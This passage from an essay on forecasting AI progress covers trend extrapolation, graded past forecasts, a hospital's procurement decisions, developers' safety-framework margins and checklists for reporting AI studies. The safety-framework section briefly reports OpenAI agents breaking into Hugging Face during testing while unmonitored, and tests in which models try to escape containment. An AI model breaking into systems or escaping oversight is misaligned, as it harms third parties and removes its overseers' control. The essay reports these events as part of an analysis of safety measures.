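| March 2026 | September 2026 | 157.9 | 163.3 | 167 |

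The trend forecast beat persistence, which assumes no change, all three times, but it was always too low. Three forecasts are not much evidence, particularly because record scores can never fall, so persistence can never be too high. The 2024 forecast was hardly better than persistence because it was based on a single small gain, just before frontier progress sped up.

Someone who had dropped that first gain in March 2026 and averaged only the last two would have predicted 165.7 for September, which is closer to the true score. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite, that forecasts for their technologies generally improved as they used more history. They tried up to 35 years, though only five technologies had records that long. Old data improves a forecast unless the rate has changed, in which case it misleads. In March 2025, nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the 15.8-point gain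 reflected a lasting change in the rate or an unusually good year.

The projection for March 2029 is about 190, with a typical error of about plus or minus 20 points, which is more than the frontier gained in either of the last two years. Projections of time horizons are even more uncertain because time horizons grow exponentially. At METR's slower doubling time of 196 days, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 160 hours, or four working weeks, after two years. At the faster doubling time of 89 days, it would reach about 3,500 hours, or most of two working years.

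### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the mean gain never changes, and every growing quantity eventually meets some limit. A team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's time horizons might be close to one. They fitted an S-curve

$$h=\gamma\,S(\delta_1 d+\delta_2),$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $d$ the release date, $\gamma$ the ceiling and $S$ a function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest halfway to the ceiling. The best fit put that point on June 6, 2025, so it left room for less than one more doubling.

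METR's estimates are stronger evidence against the S-curve than the on-trend models that OpenAI and Anthropic released the day the paper appeared. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed midpoint, has a horizon of about 3 hours, and the curve allows at most one doubling after the midpoint. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, though the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is within one doubling of GPT-5's. Claude Mythos Preview's is at least 16 hours, which is more than one doubling. The curve may have done poorly partly because the team minimised squared errors in hours, which gives a few of the newest models most of the influence over its shape. The team claimed only that a plateau was plausible.

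In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but objects to the assumption that it will flatten at the moment someone analyses it. He cites the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off while they kept falling, and the *World Energy Outlook*, which repeatedly and wrongly predicted that solar installation would stop growing so fast. His example of a trend that did flatten is the airspeed record, which rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine.

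For a trend that no one understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, under which a process that has lasted $t$ years has a chance of

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

of lasting at least $s$ more. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives a 50% chance of seven more years and only a 22% chance of less than two. But the rule depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and both Epoch's index and METR's horizons sped up in 2024. If we count from there, the chance that the faster rate ends within two years is 50%. The same rule also applies to limitations. Chatbots have made confident false statements for as long as there have been chatbots, so Lindy's law predicts that they will go on doing so for years. The rule cannot decide between a long trend and a long-lived weakness when the two conflict.

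A projection should be more reliable if it accounts for the causes of a trend, and some causes point to a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, used little of the companies' computing power at first and so could grow faster than their training budgets. If it starts at 1% of the training budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget grows fourfold, it fills the budget after five years and can then grow no faster than the budget. If it starts at 10%, it takes two and a half years. The argument for a slowdown is sound, but the date depends on figures that companies keep private.

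The size of the world economy also limits how far a revenue trend can be projected. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, or 4.8-fold. Five more years at that rate would take it to $77 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output. Growth has to slow, but the revenue figures don't show when.

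Sudden jumps can also make a forecast too low. OpenAI's o1 is the standard example, because its longer reasoning came from a new training method that no one could have predicted from earlier scores. A field can therefore stay on a steady trend even as each method reaches its limit, if new methods arrive in time, so AI may keep improving even if present LLMs hit a limit.

### Speed and distance

Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, made the best-known case for projecting the trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that he compared talk of an AI bubble with the early weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility although the growth in cases already showed that one was coming. Using METR's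 horizons as one of his two main sources, he expected models to manage a full eight-hour day of work by the middle of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours that February, so he was right on METR's measure, though only at a 50% success rate.

The Covid comparison works because people cared about the number of infections itself, whereas AI benchmarks are only a substitute for what people care about. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this objection to the AI research of the 1960s. They called the error the first-step fallacy, because a successful first step does not show that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. The monkey's height might rise in a perfectly straight line, and a forecast of the next few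 branches would be accurate.

The objection was right about the hand-written programs of the 1960s, which did not grow into general intelligence. But Bar-Hillel also made a stronger claim in 1960, that no program could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box, because it would have to know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Chatbots now handle such sentences easily, using a different method, learning from text. This supports the objection to the earlier methods but refutes it as a claim about all machines. The objection is hard to use as a forecast unless the critic says where a method will stop improving.

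Steve Newman makes a milder version of the same objection when he compares AI with a speedboat crossing the Pacific. In Second Thoughts, he argues that AI still has far to go because tests show it at its best. Tasks that are easy to score, with clear answers and little background to absorb, are also the easiest to train on. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to sweep the Games until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or had a teammate, and that it only carries out plans made in advance. Newman expected some of the gaps in AI to become visible only when systems that were astonishing in other ways still failed.

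A reader replied that many of Newman's examples require access more than intelligence. An AI that could read a struggling team's emails and chat history might diagnose its problems quite well. Newman's classroom of third-graders would still be difficult, but the reply is a fair warning against assuming AI can't do what it has never tried.

Not knowing the distance to a goal matters much less if the measured scale captures everything the goal requires. Suppose that AI needs a time horizon of either one month (about 167 working hours) or ten years (about 20,000) to replace a certain kind of worker. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches the first threshold in about 15 months and the second in about 43. On an exponential trend, a 120-fold uncertainty about the distance therefore becomes an uncertainty of a little over two years about the date. But if the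 job also requires something that a time horizon doesn't measure, such as earning the trust of a classroom, neither estimate applies. Newman and Schrittwieser disagree mainly about whether time horizons capture everything the goal requires.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. His group had just created one of them, MATH, a set of math contest problems. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by the following June and a little over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the best score on June 30, 2022, was 50.3%.

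The 50.3% score came out on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, a persistence forecast would have been almost perfect and the professional forecasters would have looked too optimistic. A single release then raised the record by 43 points. Formulas that assume steady steps work poorly for jumps like that, and a new benchmark with only one or two results has no trend to project.

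The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They expected a score of 57%, and the result was about 68%. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist pictures altered to fool them. Steinhardt paid a second group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the score would exceed 50.3%.

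Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH score of 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and an MMLU score at the 66th. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by running programs to do the calculations. A reader asked whether that should count, and another replied that the questions assumed no calculator. Counting it would raise the score by nearly 15 points, so a forecaster could be right under one rule and wrong under the other.

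Steinhardt also compared forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Karger and colleagues organised with one panel of AI experts and another of "superforecasters", people with strong track records on all kinds of questions. In the first stage, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record at 55%, and the record passed that a year early. The AI experts were less wrong, with a final median of 80% for 2024. Some of the superforecasters may have missed the result that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, or run out of time. Steinhardt ranked himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about equal, followed by the AI experts, then the superforecasters, with Hypermind last.

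Individual sceptics of extrapolation have also changed their positions. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised drawing straight lines through METR's data, but its author later added the note "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes researching a piece on why people were expecting AGI later and later, but events overtook it as he was finishing. Cotra made a similar admission early in 2026 and guessed that horizons on METR's kind of task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, a length that METR's current tasks could not confirm.

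### Forecasts with the answer nearby

Forecasts from a larger survey can be compared directly with persistence. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers and expecting rapid progress, forecast the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting levels for the benchmarks below include OpenAI's o3 where it had already raised the score, though some people answered before the survey showed the o3 results.

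| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
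| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than the starting level was. On SWE-bench Verified the margin was small, with the forecast off by 7.1 points and the starting level by 9.2. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench partly because some reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed and ignored the trend in the scores. They also greatly underestimated revenue. The starting figure was several months old, but even from a correct figure, the two- to threefold yearly growth that many of them cited would have given at most about $19 billion.

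Assuming no change predicted public opinion more accurately than the forecasters did. The forecasters, many of whom were worried about AI themselves, expected far more Americans to share the worry. Public opinion was the measure with the least data and the furthest from their professional expertise. Their success on other measures is therefore good evidence that people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead, but weak evidence that they can forecast how the world responds.

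*Hurtling through 2026*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), scored ten predictions, as of August 13, about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Each of five areas had one prediction with a probability of about 80% and a harder one with about 20%.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | Match a good player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
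| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short: not yet |
| Game design | Make a cheap visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

The author concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the count gives a weaker result. Five events with an 80% chance and five with a 20% chance should produce five successes by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly from mid-January. Two tasks were clearly done, and a third probably was. The mathematics paper would make four, but readers doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. The case for faster progress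 therefore depends mostly on mathematics, where AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in a couple of months.

The author delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which disagreed about the party. The author also acknowledges in a footnote that the tasks favour AI, because tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for it. None of the tasks resembles troubleshooting a team.

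### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a company that automates its own research during 2027 and quickly reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario described AI agents that were impressive in theory but bungled tasks in practice, and agents in 2025 were much like that.

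The worst miss was SWE-bench Verified. They had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. The 65% figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

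One forecast of AI time horizons shows how easily a graph can mislead people. Measured progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecast's model and 0.66 times as fast as the published line implied. That line contained an error, and it was all that most readers would have seen.

If progress stays at 65%, their sequence from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which shifts the sequence to mid-2028 through mid-2030. They lengthened their forecasts during 2025, then shortened them slightly in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Forecasts should change with new evidence, so the latest one is a poor guide to what the forecast will be a year later.

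Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an earlier and similar forecast, has been tested for longer. It predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum judged three of its main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that freely downloadable models would fade, mattered to the essay's argument about competition between countries.

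Driverless cars are the usual warning against projecting AI progress. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that he wanted to make sure the boy would not need one. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla had none in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Arizona that year. So the technology arrived there roughly when Urmson hoped, but his son would still have needed a licence almost anywhere else. A car that drives well on most trips is much easier to build than one that people can trust on every trip, and a trend in average performance measures progress towards the first kind of car.

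Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way. He also said that people should stop training radiologists, and a country that had followed this advice would now have a worse shortage. Dan Luu, the programmer who audited Ed Zitron, had earlier checked the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for projecting exponential growth in computing. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%, but Luu found fewer than one in ten of his predictions correct. Kurzweil was most reliable in predicting cheaper computing, and many of his errors came from assuming that people would soon use it in the ways he imagined.

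The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey, has the longest regular record of graded predictions. Its authors end each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they scored 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. They grade their own predictions, but they never edit the wording, and they publish a reason for every verdict. These rates can't be compared with a coin toss, because most of the predictions were of specific events that seldom happen in any given year.

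They did better on what companies would build and sell (75%) than on investment and geopolitics (38% each), although the last two figures are each based on only four predictions. Many of their wrong predictions came true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this wrong in 2024, before it came true.

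## Which kind of evidence suits which decision?

A company choosing a chip supplier for 2019 could safely have ignored the State of AI Report's prediction about the trade war, but a company deciding where to build a factory could have used it. The value of evidence about AI also depends on how long it takes before people can change a decision at a reasonable cost.

The two invented systems from the start of this subject show why. System A started 18 points ahead, and system B, which was improving faster, caught up after six months. A buyer who can switch every month needs only the current scores, using A until B overtakes it. A buyer who must keep one system for $T$ months cares about the total over that time. If A starts $G$ points ahead and the gap closes by $d$ points a month, A's total advantage is

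$$GT-\tfrac12 dT^2,$$

which stays positive as long as $T<2G/d$, twice the time B needs to catch up. A is therefore the better choice for any contract shorter than 12 months, and B for any longer one, provided that the rates hold for that long.

### A hospital with three decisions

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads emergency-department notes and suggests diagnoses to the doctor. The managers must decide whether to use it this month, whether to sign a three-year contract, and how many doctors to train over the next ten years.

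For this month's decision, the managers need to test the exact version they would use on the hospital's own past cases, comparing the serious illnesses that doctors miss with and without it. The rate of improvement doesn't help here, because only the present version will advise on current patients. Published studies can suggest which mistakes to look for, but most of them tested models behind the frontier. Even if the tool makes no dangerous mistake in 300 test cases, its true rate could still be 1 in 100, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, that would be two dangerous mistakes daily. The managers would have good reason to let the tool advise doctors but not replace them, and to keep counting its mistakes.

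The contract adds a bet on the future. Say the supplier charges £100,000 a year for a fixed three-year deal, or £120,000 a year for one that the hospital can leave after any year. The freedom to leave costs £60,000 over three years. If a clearly better tool arrives by the end of the first year, being stuck with the old one would cost the hospital, say, £100,000 in each of the two remaining years. With a probability $p$ that this happens, the flexible deal is worth its price when

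$$200{,}000\,p>60{,}000,$$

or when $p$ is above 30%. So the managers need evidence about the trend, but only enough to judge whether the chance is well above or below 30%. They could look at how much successive models have gained on medical tasks, and run the supplier's earlier versions on the same 300 cases. If the contract includes upgrades to newer models, being stuck costs less and the fixed deal may win.

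Iacono warns that a supplier can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The hospital should therefore ask for notice of every change and repeat its local test each time. Otherwise, its evidence will be about a version it no longer uses.

Neither the test nor the trend is much help in planning staffing ten years ahead. Under the error formula for trend forecasts, a ten-year projection from three years of data has a typical error about 5.7 times that of a one-year projection. Even with an accurate score, the hospital would not know how many doctors it needs, as Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed.

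However, the hospital chooses new trainees every year, so the plan commits it only for the length of a doctor's training, perhaps five years rather than ten. Training too few doctors is also harder to correct than training too many, because replacing them takes another five years, whereas the hospital can cut the next intake if it has a surplus. That is a reason to keep training until there is strong evidence that the work has changed. The managers would want to know whether doctors with the tool see more patients, who answers for its mistakes, and whether trainees who rely on it still learn to diagnose without it. They can also write down now which findings would make them cut the intake.

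### What present tests are for if the trend is reliable

Someone who trusts the trend completely still needs tests of current systems, because a rate is the difference between two dated assessments divided by the time between them. Without tests of this year's models, nobody can calculate next year's rate, and testing them later may be impossible. METR, for instance, could not re-test some older models because they were no longer available. Careless tests also make the rate less accurate. If two scores taken six months apart each have an error of 3 points, the yearly rate calculated from them has an error of about 8.5 points, more than half of what the frontier gains on Epoch's index in a year.

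People also have to live with the failures of the systems they use. Better chatbots released later did not help the customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed. Unlike a developer, a patient who encounters one version of a system once can't average its results over several generations of models.

Some findings also outlast the model they came from. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion is still properly supported after models, tools and products have changed. For a hospital that still runs an older system, a 500-day-old study of that system may be the best evidence available. A benchmark result may mislead after only 20 days if the testers didn't report which scaffold they used. Findings about trust, learning and how institutions organise work often last longer than scores, but they always depend partly on the model, since doctors who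 learned to ignore a poor tool may treat a good one differently.

### Whether laboratory progress carries over

A hospital that projects a trend will mostly use scores from software, mathematics and other work that a computer can mark. One of the main disagreements between Cotra and Narayanan in their April 2025 Asterisk conversation was whether gains on such work carry over to messier tasks.

Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. A system that drives cars or books travel has to learn to handle unusual cases, and he thinks much of that learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. He also considers the cost of errors. He found tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, because the tools produce text while the agents take actions that are costly to get wrong. To test whether models understand their own situation,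 he played rock-paper-scissors with each new model, let it go first, and won every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, a model might say he could read robot minds. OpenAI's o3-mini did somewhat better, recognising that he was choosing moves to beat it, but it was still confused about taking turns.

Cotra thinks AI may become much better at learning. Ten million practice runs on video games might reduce the number of examples a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. She believes companies are attempting something like this and could succeed. She also has a different explanation for why capable models are unreliable, which is that they are still worse than people at noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once they match people at both, she thinks they could quickly become reliable in many fields. Narayanan replies that a slow process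 is most likely, though not logically necessary.

The result that would do most to change his mind is a real-world skill that developers had built entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built a dependable shopping agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to be an obstacle for long. His view would also shift a lot if a personal assistant arrived in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want it.

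Cotra was less specific about what would move her towards his view. She described a range of possibilities, from one brilliant algorithm invented in a basement to billions of examples gathered for each job. She would prefer AI to need billions of examples, because harms would then appear first in small forms that people could learn from. She had looked for a test of learning from few examples but found none that satisfied her. One existing test gives a model a phrasebook for a language it has never seen, but it does not measure fluency.

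Cotra and Narayanan both saw value in evidence of how much companies rely on AI. Cotra imagined looking inside AI companies to see trials of how much AI raises staff productivity and records of how often staff let it make purchases or lead teams. Narayanan said that seeing companies defer to AI quickly and across many areas would substantially change his views.

Some evidence of both kinds has since appeared. The Princeton group found that reliability lags behind accuracy, and OpenAI estimated how many of its researchers' tasks agents complete unaided. OpenAI's estimates resemble the inside view Cotra wanted, but the company measured itself, and AI research is the field where she expected progress to run furthest ahead of everyday work. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about hospitals, where mistakes can have serious consequences and training data is hard to collect.

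A hospital can measure how much of a benchmark gain carries over to its own cases. If a new version gains 20 points on a public medical benchmark but only 5 on the hospital's cases, managers should heavily discount the next announced gain. One pair of versions gives only a rough estimate, so they would need to repeat the comparison with every upgrade.

### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

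AI companies have to make a decision of this mixed kind about their own models. They test a model on one day and then go on training it and giving it better tools, so a dangerous ability could appear between two tests. Suppose a company wants safeguards in place before a model reaches level $C$. If it tests every $s$ months and expects gains of $r$ a month, it should act when the measured level $L$ satisfies

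$$L+rs+e\ge C,$$

where $e$ allows for the elicitation gap. $L$ comes from testing the present model and $rs$ from projecting the trend. With gains of 15 points a year, a test every six months and 3 points for elicitation, the company would act 10.5 points below the dangerous level.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and had its staff informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect test results, because the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer. That was an honest reason, but outsiders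 can check a sixfold buffer much more easily than an informal estimate.

The larger change came in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite in February. The text in force since July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has built a model that can automate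 AI research, has a clear lead, and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

One threshold in the new policy also depends on the rate of improvement. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase. Double means as much progress in one year as the earlier rate would have produced in two, so ninefold annual growth in effective compute would become 81-fold. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. In July it clarified that a steady overall rate would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

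A threshold defined by a rate is only as reliable as the measurement of the rate. If Anthropic's capability index is a fair measure of progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the recent speed-up includes values both below and above the doubling that sets the threshold. Because the threshold depends on what Anthropic "expects", the company can act before a doubling is certain, but it also judges its own expectations. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it must analyse a much riskier internal model within 30 days of identifying one. At 15 index points a year, the frontier moves about 4 to 8 points between regular reports.

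OpenAI's margin appears in how it handles uncertain results. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its purpose as "tracking and preparing for frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out its Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at that level could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Before reaching a final judgement, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Acting at this stage means some unnecessary delay if later tests clear the model, but it makes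 sense when a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

Events that summer also showed that a margin before release can come too late. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were being tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the Astra results as its reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more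 computing power.

The newer rules apply well before release. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that "we evaluate both models and safeguards at each stage", and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which tests containment against current abilities. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this approach. Both companies now rely more on repeated judgement than they did in 2023. That suits a fast-changing technology, but it requires outsiders to trust people with a commercial interest in the answer.

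### Wording a claim so that it stays true

Iacono attributes the problem of outdated findings partly to grammar. A sentence that reports what GPT-4o scored in September 2024 stays true, but "large language models achieve 68%" turns the same result into a claim about every model, including future ones. The paper sorts claims into four types because some become outdated faster than others.

| Type of claim | Example | How it ages | What authors should do at least |
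|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, or "AI can't do this" | Quickly, after a major new model or scaffold | Date the claim, list newer models, and retest some cases if the conclusion might change |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost | Quickly, when the product changes | Report the full set-up and which changes call for a new test |
| Error patterns and their causes | Overconfidence, effects of prompts | Variably, since a pattern may outlive a score | Retest typical failures and state which cause should carry over |
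| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, workflow | Often slowly | Keep the model details and ask whether the effect depends on them |

Iacono then proposes six reporting practices:

1. State which type of claim the paper makes.
2. Publish the exact model, access route, settings, tools and dates.
3. When the journal accepts the paper, add a note listing newer releases and the conclusions they might affect.
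4. For a claim that matters and is likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to run on a later model.
5. Keep the original analysis intact and publish any update as a separate, dated version.
6. Name the event or date that will prompt a review, and write results in dated language.

The paper follows these practices itself. It includes a statement of what its author could and couldn't record about the AI system used to write it, and a review date in July 2027.

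Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for the same purpose. Three items identify the model, its provider and the dates of testing. Three cover the model's tier, whether the paper makes a claim about the frontier, and what it compares the model with. Five describe the set-up, including reasoning mode, tools and prompts, and the last two cover the number of runs and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of capability claim or the status of the model's reasoning mode, if it has one. Reporting these three items, which they call the Core 3, would take about two sentences.

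A separate specification for the checklist instead bases rejection on the model version and test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two lists. The core should include the test date, because a reader who knows it can look up which models were at the frontier at the time.

Their invented study of GPT-4o mini shows the difference this makes. Its conclusion reached the public as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". That sentence makes a claim about current ability, the type that ages fastest, but gives no model, date or standard for failure. Suppose the study used 100 written cases in March 2026, and the model named the right diagnosis in 52 of them while a panel of doctors managed 74. The authors could have written:

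In March 2026, GPT-4o mini (gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18), a lower-tier model with no reasoning mode, named the correct diagnosis in 52 of 100 written cases, while a panel of doctors named it in 74. The study did not test a frontier model, and GPT-4o mini received one plain prompt per case, with no tools or web search.

This wording will still be true in 2036. It replaces "fails" with a comparison and makes clear to the hospital's managers that the result doesn't cover the tool they are considering. A headline writer has less room, but "Cheaper AI model trails doctors in written diagnosis test" is short enough and accurate. If the study had found instead that doctors accepted the model's wrong answers when it sounded confident, the claim would be partly about people. The paper would then need to discuss whether doctors would treat a better model the same way.

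The cases to be rerun should be chosen carefully in advance. Iacono suggests choosing those most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult cases and important failures. Suppose a newer model is run on 20 of the 48 cases that GPT-4o mini got wrong, and it gets nine right. Some of that gain may be luck, because GPT-4o mini might also get a few right on a second attempt. Running both models on the same 20 cases would separate real improvement from luck.

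### What the checklists cost, and whether they work

Disclosure costs little, but keeping a claim current may be expensive. Iacono accepts that a full rerun after every release would be expensive, disruptive and often unnecessary, and would reserve reruns for claims that are consequential and likely to change. The cost also depends on the test. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 can cost more than $20,000, while running 100 short written cases would cost a tiny fraction of that, excluding doctors' time to mark the answers. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that only a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry will be able to test frontier models thoroughly, leaving independent academics with older models that are free to use. They want research funders to pay for access, which would cover the cost but not shorten trials.

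A more serious objection is that nobody has shown that these checklists improve decisions. No one has validated Iacono's proposed claim types, or shown that two reviewers would sort the same claims alike or that a small rerun predicts the result of a full one. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate what their checklist would achieve. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but even if the gap between published tests and the frontier has shrunk by then, that wouldn't show that the checklist was the cause, or that any doctor or buyer chose better. Of the 3,052 papers whose full text they could check, only 36 reported every item of the set-up that applied.

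Dated wording could do some harm. If every negative finding comes with a note that newer models might do better, a supplier can use it to dismiss any failure. The hospital can respond by asking the supplier to run the newer model on the same cases.

To test this directly, researchers could show one group of hospital buyers the original abstract and another the reworded one, then ask both whether they would buy a specific current tool. If the researchers had already tested that tool on local cases, they could see which group chose better.
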